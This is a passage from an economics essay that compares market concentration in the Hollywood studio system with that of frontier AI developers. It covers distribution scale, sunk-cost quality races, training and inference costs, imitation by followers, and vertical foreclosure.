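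n^(1/α − 1)

At α = 1.5, ten times as many films reduce the spread by a little more than half instead of two thirds. When α is 1 or less, adding films does not reduce the spread.

Columbia's results in the 1970s suggest that even a major studio's slate gave limited protection against losses. Conant reports that the company lost $40.7 million in 1971 and $65 million in 1973, then made $24.9 million from filmed entertainment in 1974. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* alone brought in about 30 percent of Columbia's theatrical rentals in 1978. Small distributors were even more exposed. Avco-Embassy released six pictures in 1977 and lost $4.3 million on rentals of $19 million, although a large financial company backed it.

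### Distribution without exchanges

The economic geographer Allen Scott, in *A New Map of Hollywood and the World*, traces the majors' market power since the Second World War mainly to economies of scale in distribution. The majors release different films through the same routine, so a central office can run many regional offices with one set of procedures. Heavy advertising adds to the advantage. Scott notes that marketing and distributing a blockbuster often costs at least as much as making it.

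In 1997 the four largest companies had 74.6 percent of the American distribution business but only 33.5 percent of production. Few of the many companies that could make a film could also get it into theatres across the country. In 1999 the majors' films averaged $46.1 million at the domestic box office, compared with $2.3 million for films from independent distributors. Distribution accounts for only part of that gap, because the majors also made more expensive films and could choose which independent productions to take on.

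Scott also discusses a study of Canada by Globerman and Vining, who thought film distribution there was competitive enough because the large distributors took turns in the lead and small ones could easily enter at the bottom. Scott replies that in the United States outsiders rarely get from the bottom to the top. The record since 1939 supports Scott, because Disney is the only company that has risen to the top and stayed there.

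Scott expected the majors to keep their lead after electronic distribution arrived, because they could spend more on publicity. They have kept it so far, even though theatres now receive digital files instead of reels, so the cost of making and moving prints cannot have been the main source of the modern majors' advantage.

The media scholar Nicholas Garnham argued in the 1980s that power and profit in the cultural industries lie mainly in distribution rather than production. Film fits this claim well because each film is a gamble for its producer, while a distributor earns something from many films and decides which of them reach the public.

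Garnham's claim implies that in AI, most of the money will go to the companies that reach customers, regardless of whose models they use. This looked plausible in 2023, when Microsoft was doing well with products that ran on OpenAI's models. Most business spending on AI now goes to three companies that make their own models, but these companies also sell directly to customers, so their success is not strong evidence against Garnham. It does suggest that a model's maker can often do without a separate distributor, which few film producers could.

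### Training costs and running costs

The average cost of a model's output is

AC(Q) = F/Q + c

where F is the cost of training, Q is the number of tokens sold over the model's life and c is the cost of inference per token. As Q grows, F/Q shrinks towards zero and average cost approaches c. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected F to be very high and c low. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can, though they allowed that a few might survive. Behind the frontier they expected intense competition.

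The training cost F corresponds to the cost of shooting a film, so spreading it over more customers is an economy of scale in production. A model can therefore have very large economies of scale even if none of them come from distribution.

How much volume matters depends on the size of F. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives an estimate of about $500 million for training GPT-4.5. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The table below uses $500 million and $10 billion as values of F. It also assumes that inference costs $0.35 per million tokens, which is simply half the average price of $0.70 that Menlo's survey gives for closed models.

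| Tokens sold over the model's life | Average cost per million tokens if training costs $500 million | Average cost per million tokens if training costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $0.85 | $10.35 |
| 5 quadrillion | $0.45 | $2.35 |
| 50 quadrillion | $0.36 | $0.55 |

At a price of $0.70, the cheaper model needs $1 billion in revenue to cover its training and inference costs, and the more expensive one needs $20 billion. If a model has only four months to earn back its costs, as GPT-5 did, earning $20 billion requires annualized revenue of $60 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both have more revenue than that, so they could perhaps cover the costs. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could not, unless it had another business to draw on, as Google does.

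These numbers also give a rough minimum efficient scale. A generative AI market of $200 billion a year has room for about three developers that each need $60 billion a year. If training costs $500 million, each developer needs only $3 billion a year, and the market has room for more than sixty. The assumptions are too rough to read much into the match between the first estimate and today's three leaders. Developers also keep selling older models, so they have longer than four months to recover training costs.

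The fixed cost, F, is uncertain. In a polemic against the idea that expensive training protects a developer, Grogan cites a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's R1 and argues that the huge sums spent on training were never technically necessary. But Vipra and Korinek point out that many estimates of computing cost count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

Inference has turned out to be a large cost too. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, running and selling the model used up nearly all its revenue. The more it costs to serve each customer relative to the price, the less a developer gains from spreading the cost of training over more customers.

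### Whether large providers serve models more cheaply

For an AI model, distribution largely means running it for customers. The argument about film distribution therefore applies directly only if the unit cost of running the model, c, is lower for a large provider than for a small one.

Providers can lower the cost per token, up to a point, by processing requests together, which is called batching. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and this takes about as long for many requests as for one. Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour and generates 100 tokens a second for each request (these numbers are invented). If it handles one request at a time, it generates 360,000 tokens an hour, at about $56 per million. If it handles 200 at a time at the same speed, it generates 72 million, at about $0.28 per million. Once the chips reach the limit of how fast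 they can calculate, adding more requests slows every request.

Batching requests saves a great deal of money, but a provider does not have to be very large to benefit. Once it has enough traffic to fill its batches, its second thousand servers cost about as much per token as its first thousand. It needs enough demand for each model, because requests for different models cannot share a batch. A company that hosts one popular open-weight model may therefore do better than a larger company that hosts fifty unpopular ones. The biggest models need more traffic because each copy occupies many chips.

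Idle time also raises the cost per token. If a server costs r an hour and can generate m tokens an hour, and customers use a fraction u of its capacity, each token costs r/(m × u), so halving u doubles the cost. Large providers have an advantage because fluctuations in their customers' demand partly cancel out. With n similar customers who act independently, the fluctuation in total demand relative to its average falls as 1/√n, so going from 100 customers to 10,000 cuts it by 90 percent.

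Real customers' demand is not independent, though, because most office workers in a country start at about the same time, and signing up more of them makes the morning peak bigger. A provider with customers on several continents can fill the quiet hours, and a lab can use spare chips for research. A small lab can get much of the same benefit by renting capacity as needed from a cloud provider, which pools the demand of all its customers, so this is an economy of scale for cloud providers more than for labs.

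Renting chips as needed usually costs more per hour than a long commitment, and none may be available when chips are scarce. Large developers therefore sign contracts for capacity well ahead of time. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips and also pays Amazon for cloud services, according to Grogan. Such a commitment turns part of c into a fixed cost, because the developer owes the money whether or not its next model sells, just as Paramount had to pay for its Kansas City office in a year of bad films. A developer with a large and steady customer base can safely commit to more.

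The labs also need something like the exchanges' salesmen. Large businesses often want a negotiated contract, a security review and help fitting a model into their systems. Narayanan and Kapur describe how labs now send engineers to work with customers and form partnerships with consulting companies. This is expensive, but a lab does not have to start again with each new model. A business that already uses one Anthropic model can often move to the next by changing the model's name in its software. Similarly, a film salesman already in a theatre owner's office could offer him next month's film at little extra cost. In both cases, the saving goes to companies that regularly release new products and already have customers to offer them to.

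Network effects seem to have added little so far. Vipra and Korinek thought they were minor in 2023, although conversations with users could help train better models. Narayanan and Kapur reached a similar view three years later. Business customers have mostly refused to let developers train on their data, and OpenAI's GPT store, where people could offer their own versions of ChatGPT, did not succeed.

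### Renting a way to the customer

Models reach users through four main channels, and a newcomer needs something different for each.

| Channel | Example | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | ChatGPT | People who know about the app and choose it |
| API | Software that sends requests to Anthropic | Software companies willing to try another supplier |
| Cloud marketplace | A lab's model on sale through Amazon's cloud | An agreement with the cloud provider |
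| Assistant built into other products | Copilot in Microsoft 365, Gemini in Google Workspace | Ownership of the product or a deal with its owner |

Developers have the most control when they offer their own app, but they have to win each user separately. If they sell through a cloud marketplace, customers do not have to approve and pay a new supplier. Built-in assistants have the strongest economies of scope. Microsoft already has contracts, sales staff and monthly billing for its office software, and Narayanan and Kapur point out that an assistant added to the package seems free to the customer. A start-up cannot match this alone. It can try to buy a place in another company's product, but exclusive cloud deals and default placements can prevent that.

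Even so, a new developer can rent most of what it needs. It can rent computing capacity, use a cloud provider's billing system, and offer its model through OpenRouter. It can also publish the weights and let other companies host the model.

Some film producers in the 1940s could rent distribution too. United Artists distributed independents' films, and RKO took on some, including Samuel Goldwyn's. Hanssen mentions David O. Selznick as an independent who flourished under the studio system. But these were established producers, and United Artists worked with only a few of them. Its salesmen also had to persuade theatres to book each film. OpenRouter, by contrast, can add a model without dropping another, and a customer can try it for a few cents.

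Making a film or model available is much easier than getting customers to choose it, however, and most films that reach theatres earn very little. Publicity, which Scott emphasises in film, probably matters less in AI because business customers can compare models on hundreds of benchmarks before they buy. An unknown company with an excellent model can therefore expect customers to notice it quickly, but it still has to complete the security reviews and contract negotiations that its larger rivals finished years ago.

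### Scarce chips and scarce screens

A low price is of no use to a customer if the seller has no capacity left, as Moonshot's would-be subscribers found in July 2026. AI may therefore be harder to enter than it looks from the low prices of open-weight models, even though Narayanan and Kapur describe routing tools that make it simple to switch an app from one API to another.

Film producers had a similar problem with theatres, because a screen can show only one film at a time. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a government report, describes the large distributors' control of the most important theatres as probably a bigger obstacle to new producers of quality pictures than block booking.

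Access to a distributor was not enough for Goldwyn. RKO handled his films, but in much of the western United States he depended on Fox's theatres. He and other producers later won $300,000 in damages because Fox's theatre companies had used their buying power to hold down the film rentals they paid. A lab that can list its model everywhere but cannot get enough chips is in a comparable position.

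Chips are easier to replace than screens, though. A producer who wanted an audience in Philadelphia needed a theatre there, but a request from Philadelphia can run in a data centre in Texas. Narayanan and Kapur stress this lack of local markets, which makes it harder to hold a regional monopoly of the kind a theatre chain could have. Developers can also redesign a model to need less computing per token, whereas a feature film always took up a whole screen.

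Observers also disagree about how long chips will stay scarce. Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage temporary, with $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure expected by the early 2030s. They compare it to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years and prices collapsed. They also report the view of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects scarcity to keep the labs' gross margins high.

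Narayanan and Kapur's own figures are a reason to doubt that the shortage will end quickly. They calculate that at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to recover the investment within five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. If companies come to expect margins that thin, they may cancel data centres long before capacity becomes plentiful. Narayanan and Kapur also acknowledge that cheaper tokens could increase demand enough to fill much of the new capacity.

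Theatre seats, by contrast, became plentiful because fewer people went to the movies. According to Conant, attendance at indoor theatres fell from 3.35 billion in 1948 to 1.01 billion in 1958, as Americans stayed home to watch television.

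## Rising production outlays as the other explanation of concentration

Monogram, Republic and PRC had national distribution in the 1940s but earned very little compared with the eight majors, whose films cost far more to make. The majors may therefore have owed their position to their films. If audiences prefer expensive films, a studio that outspends its rivals takes customers from them, and they must spend more too or settle for the cheap end of the market. A few companies could come to dominate this way even if distribution cost nothing.

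The economist John Sutton gave a general account of this process in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. A studio that closes can sell its land and cameras, but it cannot get back what it spent shooting a film nobody wants to see. Technology sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, at about the same level for every firm. Firms choose their endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, to make customers willing to pay more. The economic historian Bakker (2003), in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, treats nearly all spending on film production as endogenous, because the minimum cost of making a film is tiny compared with the market.

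### Why a larger market may not have more firms

Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product whatever its price, and N identical firms each decide how much to supply, knowing that extra output lowers the price for everyone. Economists call this Cournot competition. In equilibrium, a fraction 1/N of the price is profit margin. Each firm has sales of S/N, so before paying its cost of entry it earns

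S/N × 1/N = S/N²

If entry costs a fixed amount F, firms keep entering until S/N² has fallen to F. The number of firms is then

N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, start from a formula in which a market 100 times as large has ten times as many firms. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each entrant pushes the price down, but it grows without limit, so concentration falls towards zero.

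Now let each firm choose the quality of its product, u, at a cost of u to the power g. If g is 2, doubling quality costs four times as much, and if g is 4, it costs sixteen times as much. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. When one firm offers quality v and its N − 1 rivals all offer u, the firm earns

S × [1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)v/u)]²

With v equal to u, this is S/N² again. Raising v a little above u brings in extra profit at a proportional rate of 2S(N − 1)²/N³, while the cost of quality rises at a proportional rate of g × u^g. The firm stops improving its product when the two are equal:

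2S(N − 1)²/N³ = g × u^g

Free entry again leaves each firm just covering its costs, so u^g = S/N². Putting this into the equation above gives 2(N − 1)²/N = g, or

N + 1/N − 2 = g/2

Market size, S, cancels out, so the number of firms does not depend on it. The number depends on g, which measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. It is about 2.6 when g is 2 and about 3.7 when g is 4. Since the number of firms must be whole, the market has room for two firms in the first case and three in the second.

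| Market size S | Firms if entry costs 1 | Firms if quality costs u² | Each firm's spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2.6 | 365 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.6 | 1,459 |

In the last two columns, all the growth of the market goes into higher spending per firm. A newcomer in the largest market has to spend 100 times as much as it would in the smallest.

Customers don't necessarily lose from this. With g at 2, the price stays at about 1.6 times the unit cost of production while quality grows with the square root of S, so a market four times as large offers twice the quality at the same price. Ford and Stern simulated a more realistic version, in which firms compete on quality only once the market reaches a certain size. Past that point, the number of firms slowly falls and the price rises, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for each dollar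 throughout. The calculation leaves out variety, which customers may care about.

The exact number of firms depends on the assumptions of Cournot competition and identical firms, and on much else that varies between industries. Sutton therefore settled for a weaker result that holds more widely. Ellickson (2000) restates this result in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*. If a firm that spends K times as much on quality as any rival can always earn at least a fraction δ of total market sales, then the largest firm's share cannot fall below some minimum, however large the market grows.

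No firm can keep spending more on quality than it earns from sales. If the largest firm has a share m of total market sales S, then no firm spends more than mS, and a newcomer could spend K times as much as anyone else for at most KmS. It would earn at least δS. If m were smaller than δ/K, this would be profitable, so the market could not stay that fragmented. For example, if spending three times as much as anyone else always brought in 30 percent of market sales, the largest firm would have a share of at least 10 percent.

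Ellickson tested this by comparing supermarkets with small grocery stores in many American cities. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores with a wider range of goods, while small grocers compete mostly on location. As cities get larger, the lowest combined share of the four biggest firms levels off above 30 percent among supermarkets but falls below 10 percent among small grocers.

The result doesn't apply if outspending rivals wins few customers. Sutton's example was flow meters, which come in different types for different uses. A company that greatly improves one type wins few buyers of the others, so a spending race is unprofitable.

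### How the race began in film

In 1909 a typical film cost between $550 and $1,100 to make, at 1927 prices. It lasted up to about fifteen minutes, and theatres showed it in a mixed programme with newsreels, cartoons, comedies and travelogues. European companies made about half of the films released in the United States.

The first long films showed that audiences would pay more for something better. The Italian *Dante's Inferno* played for two weeks in thousand-seat theatres in New York and Boston at a dollar a ticket, while ordinary films played for two days at five or ten cents. In November 1911 Zukor advanced $35,000 for a film with Sarah Bernhardt. It grossed about $60,000, which didn't cover its costs, but Zukor regarded it as an experiment and concluded that such films had a great future.

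Walter W. Irwin, who managed a distribution company, gave figures for the gain in 1915. A theatre that showed an average feature and changed it daily took in $300 a day and kept $125. If it doubled its spending on film rental and advertising and showed one heavily promoted film all week, it could take in $550 and keep $300.

But most of that gain went to the theatre. A producer who sold films by the foot or rented them for a flat fee earned little extra from making a better one. Paramount's contracts gave its producers 65 percent of the rentals, and it later began charging large theatres a share of their takings too. Bakker doubts that the spending race could have been profitable without these changes. Distribution therefore mattered to the race apart from the cost of exchanges, because it determined whether the company that paid for quality also got the reward.

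Once producers could collect the returns on their films, their spending rose quickly. William Fox's company spent $92,000 on films in 1914 and $4 million in 1917, adjusted for inflation. A national distribution network cost between $520,000 and $780,000 a year to run in 1919, and by then films were a leading studio's largest expense.

Companies that spent less than the leaders did badly. Triangle hired famous stage actors but spent about $30,000 a picture when Paramount was spending $65,000 to $75,000, and it was in receivership by early 1919. Balboa, in Long Beach, put its money into making many films of reasonable quality, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1917 with seventeen of them unreleased. Spending heavily did not guarantee success either, since World Film Corporation did so for about three years and then went bankrupt.

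Bakker finds the pattern that Sutton's theory predicts. The combined share of the four largest producers fell as the American market grew, until feature films became the standard product in the mid-1910s. The share then stopped falling, without having dropped below about 20 percent, and rose again as the market kept growing. Concentration in distribution followed a few years later. The data on distribution are patchy, but this order is hard to explain if economies of scale in distribution were the initial cause of concentration.

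Eight companies, some of them formed by later mergers, eventually dominated the industry, and none was European. The European decline began before the First World War, which is usually blamed for it. The European share of American releases had already fallen from about half in 1910 to roughly a fifth by the time the war started. In neutral Sweden, American films' share of the market rose from 5 percent in 1913 to 81 percent in 1919. European companies released as much footage in the United States in 1919 as in 1914, but they became marginal because the market had grown so much.

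Some European film companies misjudged the race to spend more on films. In 1914, when American leaders were spending at least $10,000 on a single film, Léon Gaumont told his American manager to spend no more than that on the whole year's production. Charles Pathé thought features were a fad and backed serials. Other companies had better plans that the war ruined. Denmark's Nordisk, for example, had bought distributors and theatres in Germany, and in 1917 the German government forced it to merge them into another company. The war probably took away Europe's best chance to compete on spending, even if it didn't start the decline of European film. Bakker claims only that sunk costs explain the decline better than the alternatives, because the data are too incomplete to support a stronger claim.

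### Hollywood from 1948 to 2018

*How Hollywood survived*, a conference abstract by Bakker, applies the same theory to the seventy years after 1948. The cost of starting a film company fell sharply in that time, and television, video and the internet created new ways to reach an audience. One would expect many more companies to have entered and stayed.

Concentration rose by 10 percent even though the real value of the American market grew at least fifteenfold. Real production outlays grew fivefold, the variety of films fell by 30 percent, and the combined share of the four largest companies reached its highest level since 1901. Bakker concludes that competitive escalation explains this better than an efficient scale of distribution, the spreading of risk over many films, collusion, or the advantages of clustering in one place. The abstract reports these results without the underlying data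 series, so they are weaker evidence than the findings on the silent era.

The figures rule out the simple model with a fixed cost of entry, in which a market fifteen times as large would have nearly four times as many firms (√15). They don't fit the simple model of quality competition either. In that model each firm's spending grows in step with the market, but Hollywood's production spending grew only a third as much. One likely reason is that television and video brought in money from films the studios had already made. Another is marketing, which the production figure presumably leaves out. Sutton's weaker result, that concentration has a floor, is consistent with all the figures.

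Scott and Bakker also disagree about marketing. Scott counts heavy publicity among the advantages of a large distributor, whereas Bakker counts it among the outlays that studios escalated. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a studio chooses how much to spend on promoting a film and cannot get the money back, but a company with a national organisation gets more out of each advertisement. Large distributors also had lower costs. In 1929 an exchange's operating costs were 15 percent of the business it handled if it belonged to a national network and 35 percent if it was independent.

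Small producers can survive even when there is a floor under concentration. Bakker (2012), in *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries*, calls the escalation of spending a "quality race" and finds that such races increased concentration. Yet entertainment markets also split into expensive blockbusters and cheap niche products. Bakker traces this split, unlike the increase in concentration, to the fact that almost all the revenue from an extra sale of an existing work is profit. Republic's westerns were at the cheap end in the 1940s. In AI, many small, inexpensive models could survive without making the frontier any less concentrated.

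### Training runs as sunk outlays

A training run is a clear case of an endogenous sunk cost. The developer chooses how much compute to use in the hope of a better model, and cannot resell the computing time if the model is worse than expected. The cost of the data centre is not sunk in the same way, because the data centre can train the next model or run another company's.

Spending on single training runs has risen very fast. Estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, range from about $63 million to more than $100 million. GPT-4.5 probably cost several times as much two years later, and Amodei's forecast for 2025 or 2026 went as high as $10 billion. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by the blogger tmychow, extrapolates from the jump between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to estimate that a leading model in 2028 would cost about $19 billion. A run of that size would need a data centre costing between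 $152 billion and $304 billion, assuming its owner recovers the cost from four years of training runs. Even Microsoft could pay the upper figure only by spending all its cash and four years of free cash flow, or by borrowing as much as it could.

These figures are rough, and tmychow assumes that computing power will hardly get cheaper. But if they are even approximately right, training costs have grown with the market, as they would in a quality race. If technology set the cost instead, it would have become less of an obstacle as AI revenue grew.

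Spending more must also win customers, and it evidently does on OpenRouter, where switching between models is easy. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, a model typically stayed among the five most used there for only three weeks, which tmychow attributes to how closely API customers follow performance.

The case of flow meters suggests another test, which is whether money spent on one product also wins customers from the rest of the market. In film it increasingly did, because features took over from all the other formats. Bakker measures this by the share of features in all released footage, which rose steeply in the 1910s. Spending on general-purpose models has a similar effect. A better model is usually better at programming, translation and legal work together, so a specialist in any of these fields has to compete with the developers of general-purpose models.

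The fit is imperfect because different models led in different uses, even in tmychow's data. Programmers preferred Claude, while Google's Gemini led in translation and legal work. If such preferences are strong and lasting, a developer can keep its customers without matching the largest training budget, so more developers can stay in the market.

tmychow draws a parallel with chip manufacturing. The cost of a leading factory used to double every four years, and the number of companies able to make the most advanced chips fell from 26 in the early 2000s to three in 2020. A factory is very hard to copy, however, even for a rival with plenty of money. Whether AI goes the same way depends a great deal on how easily a rival can copy a model.

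### Natural monopoly or a few rivals

In symbols, Vipra and Korinek's claim that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly means that, where C(Q) is the cost of producing Q units,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Narechania, first alone and then with Sitaraman, has also argued that AI may be such a market, partly because of the same high fixed costs and partly because a popular model yields more user data, which improves it and attracts more users.

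Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They look only at the market for general-purpose models and leave out chips, cloud computing and the effects of owning several stages of supply.

They reply that training costs a lot in dollars but little relative to the size of the market. They take $1 billion as a plausible cost for GPT-5, add about $5 billion for inference, and compare the total with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. They argue that costs on this scale need not keep competitors out. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs, and several firms compete in both industries.

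This argument works well against natural monopoly but less well against Sutton, because it treats the cost of training as fixed, so that it matters less as the market grows. In a quality race, the leaders spend more because the market has grown. A $1 billion run was about 8 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A $10 billion run, the top of Amodei's forecast, would be about 12 percent of the $81 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by the end of October 2026. The second revenue figure is six times the first, but the training run may be no less of a burden.

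Prices follow a similar pattern. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, its best model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. But in November 2026 OpenAI again charged $10, for GPT-6 Astra. A given level of ability has become much cheaper, while the best available model costs about what it did before. In the simple quality model, too, the price stays steady while the product keeps improving.

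Those who attribute concentration to rising production outlays respond to the argument about user data by saying that developers no longer rely on it much. Since late 2024, a large part of the improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning. The developer gives a model difficult problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics questions, and lets it make many attempts. It then adjusts the weights so that the reasoning behind the correct attempts becomes more likely. Progress depends on many good problems and realistic virtual environments for the model to practise in. A company with a billion users has no special advantage in producing these.

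That is a good reason to doubt that AI will become a monopoly in the way social networks did. But although reinforcement learning has weakened one cause of concentration, it has given the labs another way to outspend each other. Engineers who build training environments are expensive, a lab cannot recover their wages if the resulting model fails, and it can always pay for more.

Goldstein and Salib also argue from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so a developer that spends far less than the leader can have a model nearly as good. This means g is high in the quality model. If doubling quality costs a thousand times as much, g is about 10 and N is about 6.9. The market would have room for six firms instead of two, but further growth would still not add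 a seventh.

Even this may be too generous, because u is quality as customers value it, which can differ a lot from a test score. A programming agent that finishes a job without help may be worth several times as much as one that fails at the last step, even if their benchmark scores are close. tmychow similarly argues that, across the economy, exponential spending on compute may buy only steady gains in intelligence, but those gains could bring exponential returns. In that case, g is low and the frontier has room for very few companies.

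The disagreement here is smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. Goldstein and Salib accept that roughly four companies dominate the frontier, and think a period of high profits for them may encourage innovation. Sutton's theory also predicts several firms in fierce competition. Goldstein and Salib add the claim that followers will quickly take those profits away.

### Imitation and the value of a lead

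Copyright gives a film's owner a legal monopoly on that film. After a successful gangster picture in the 1930s, other studios could make their own with different actors and a different story, but they could not copy the original and rent it to theatres. Bakker lists this protection among the features that make film production resemble research and development. Because of it, a studio could spend heavily on a film and expect to collect whatever the public would pay for it.

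An AI developer has weaker protection. If it keeps the weights secret, nobody can run an exact copy of its model, but rivals can still reproduce much of what the model does. In distillation, a rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and enough compute to train it, but it can skip much of the work of finding which training methods produce good answers. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms of use, but the ban is hard to enforce because the questions may look like ordinary customer use.

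Ideas also spread when researchers change labs. tmychow contrasts AI labs with trading firms, which protect their methods with noncompete agreements that can last up to three years. California does not allow such agreements, so a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join another.

Goldstein and Salib's main example of a fast follower is DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that training the model had cost just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

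They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. They argue that the first railway line would not have kept a monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly. At that rate, the cost of training would have fallen by about 84 percent in the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3. Better methods therefore explain most of DeepSeek's saving.

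Falling training costs explain much less about today's followers, which are far closer behind the leader. In December 2026, Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days. A cost that halves every eight months falls by only 23 percent in that time. A developer that matches the leader after three months must therefore spend nearly as much on training, unless it saves money in another way, such as distillation.

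The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Neither measurement covers the labs' unreleased models, so the lag behind their best work may be longer.

The value of a 93-day lead depends on the size of the market. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in about $20.6 billion in 93 days. The lead is worth less than that, because a good part of the revenue goes to inference and many customers would stay even if a rival caught up. But it could still repay a training run costing several billion dollars. It could not have done so at the start of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $1 billion a year, or about $250 million in 93 days.

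Customers also do not switch to a follower as soon as it matches the previous leader. In Menlo's survey, open models had a much smaller share of business spending than of business use. Goldstein and Salib observe that a leading lab can charge high prices only for tasks that open-weight models cannot do. Judging by the survey, businesses are willing to spend a great deal on those tasks, or on the support and security that come with the leading models.

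The leaders may also be improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

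This counts against Goldstein and Salib's claim that the days of improving AI mainly through pretraining were gone. It also means that a follower can be close in time but far behind in ability. At seven times the earlier pace, 93 days of progress equal about 21 months at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3.

This comparison is limited because the record covers one company, and better code prediction doesn't translate directly into a product that people will pay more for. Moonshot has almost certainly sped up as well, since it is within 93 days of the leaders on general benchmarks.

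How faster AI progress affects concentration depends on where the acceleration comes from. If the labs have found better methods and those methods leak, followers will benefit almost as much as leaders, and the cost of reaching the frontier could fall. OpenAI, however, expects that AI itself might produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A lab could then buy more research by running more copies of its best model, including an unreleased one that outsiders cannot distil. Spending would buy a longer lead than it does now, and fewer companies could afford to compete.

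## Vertical integration and the shutting out of rivals

A producer who could match MGM's spending on a film still needed good theatres to show it in, and the Big Five owned the best ones in most large American cities. Vertical integration, where one firm owns successive stages of supply, may therefore have kept out rivals that had enough money to compete on quality.

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or an outlet, or offering it on worse terms, so that they compete less well. A studio forecloses an input if it keeps its best films from an independent theatre across the street from its own. It forecloses an outlet if its theatres turn away a good film by an independent producer. Foreclosure is partial when the theatre gets the film a month late or the producer gets a lower rental. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, stresses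 that foreclosure harms competition only if the excluded rival is at least as efficient as the firm excluding it. A theatre that rejects a film because few people would see it is making an ordinary business decision.

From the 1950s, economists of the Chicago school doubted that firms had much to gain from foreclosure. A studio with a monopoly on films could already charge theatres the most they could pay, so buying the theatres would not let it collect that profit again. Barnett accepts this argument but describes an important exception. A firm that controls both stages can force newcomers to enter both at once, which costs far more than entering one. In the 1990s Microsoft gave away a web browser with Windows and used nearly exclusive contracts to keep its rival Netscape out of the main distribution channels. The film equivalent would be a new maker of expensive films having to buy theatres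 as well.

### Why a sixth of the theatres could matter

The Big Five owned only a small minority of American theatres, but figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision against the eight majors, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), show why those theatres were valuable.

| What is counted, mid-1940s | The Big Five's theatres |
|---|---|
| All theatres | 3,137 of 18,076, or about 17% |
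| Film rentals paid to the eight majors | 45% |
| First-run theatres in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people | at least 70% |
| First-run theatres in cities of 25,000 to 100,000 | 577 of 978, or about 59% |

On average, each of these theatres paid nearly four times as much in rentals as a theatre outside the five chains. The number of theatres a company owned is also a poor measure of its strength. Paramount had 1,395 of its own, Fox 636, Warner 501, Loew's 135 and RKO 109, and two or more of the five shared another 361. Loew's had fewer than 1 percent of the country's theatres, yet its studio, MGM, had the largest share of the box office.

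First-run theatres showed a film before any others in their area and charged the highest prices. In 38 of the 92 large cities, no independent theatre had first runs. This exclusion mattered more in some cities than in others. Hanssen cites figures from around 1940 showing that first runs brought in 80 percent of rental revenue in Atlanta but only 20 percent in New York, where films went on to many more neighbourhood theatres. But the Big Five also owned many of New York's neighbourhood theatres, and the companies' theatres together supplied 70 percent of the city's rentals.

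Suppose a film costs $1 million and would earn $1.2 million in rentals if every theatre were open to it. Without the Big Five's theatres, which usually supplied 45 percent of rentals, it would earn $660,000 and lose $340,000. A $50,000 western that played mostly in small towns could still make money. Being shut out of the Big Five's theatres would therefore have hurt ambitious outsiders most and left companies like Republic unharmed as long as they made cheap films. Republic's position in the 1940s fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, that Republic could not afford to make expensive films.

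### What the government alleged and what the courts decided

The government charged the Big Five with conspiring to monopolise exhibition in most of the larger cities, and all eight majors with conspiring to monopolise distribution. It also argued that combining production, distribution and exhibition was itself illegal, according to the summary published with the U.S. Supreme Court decision.

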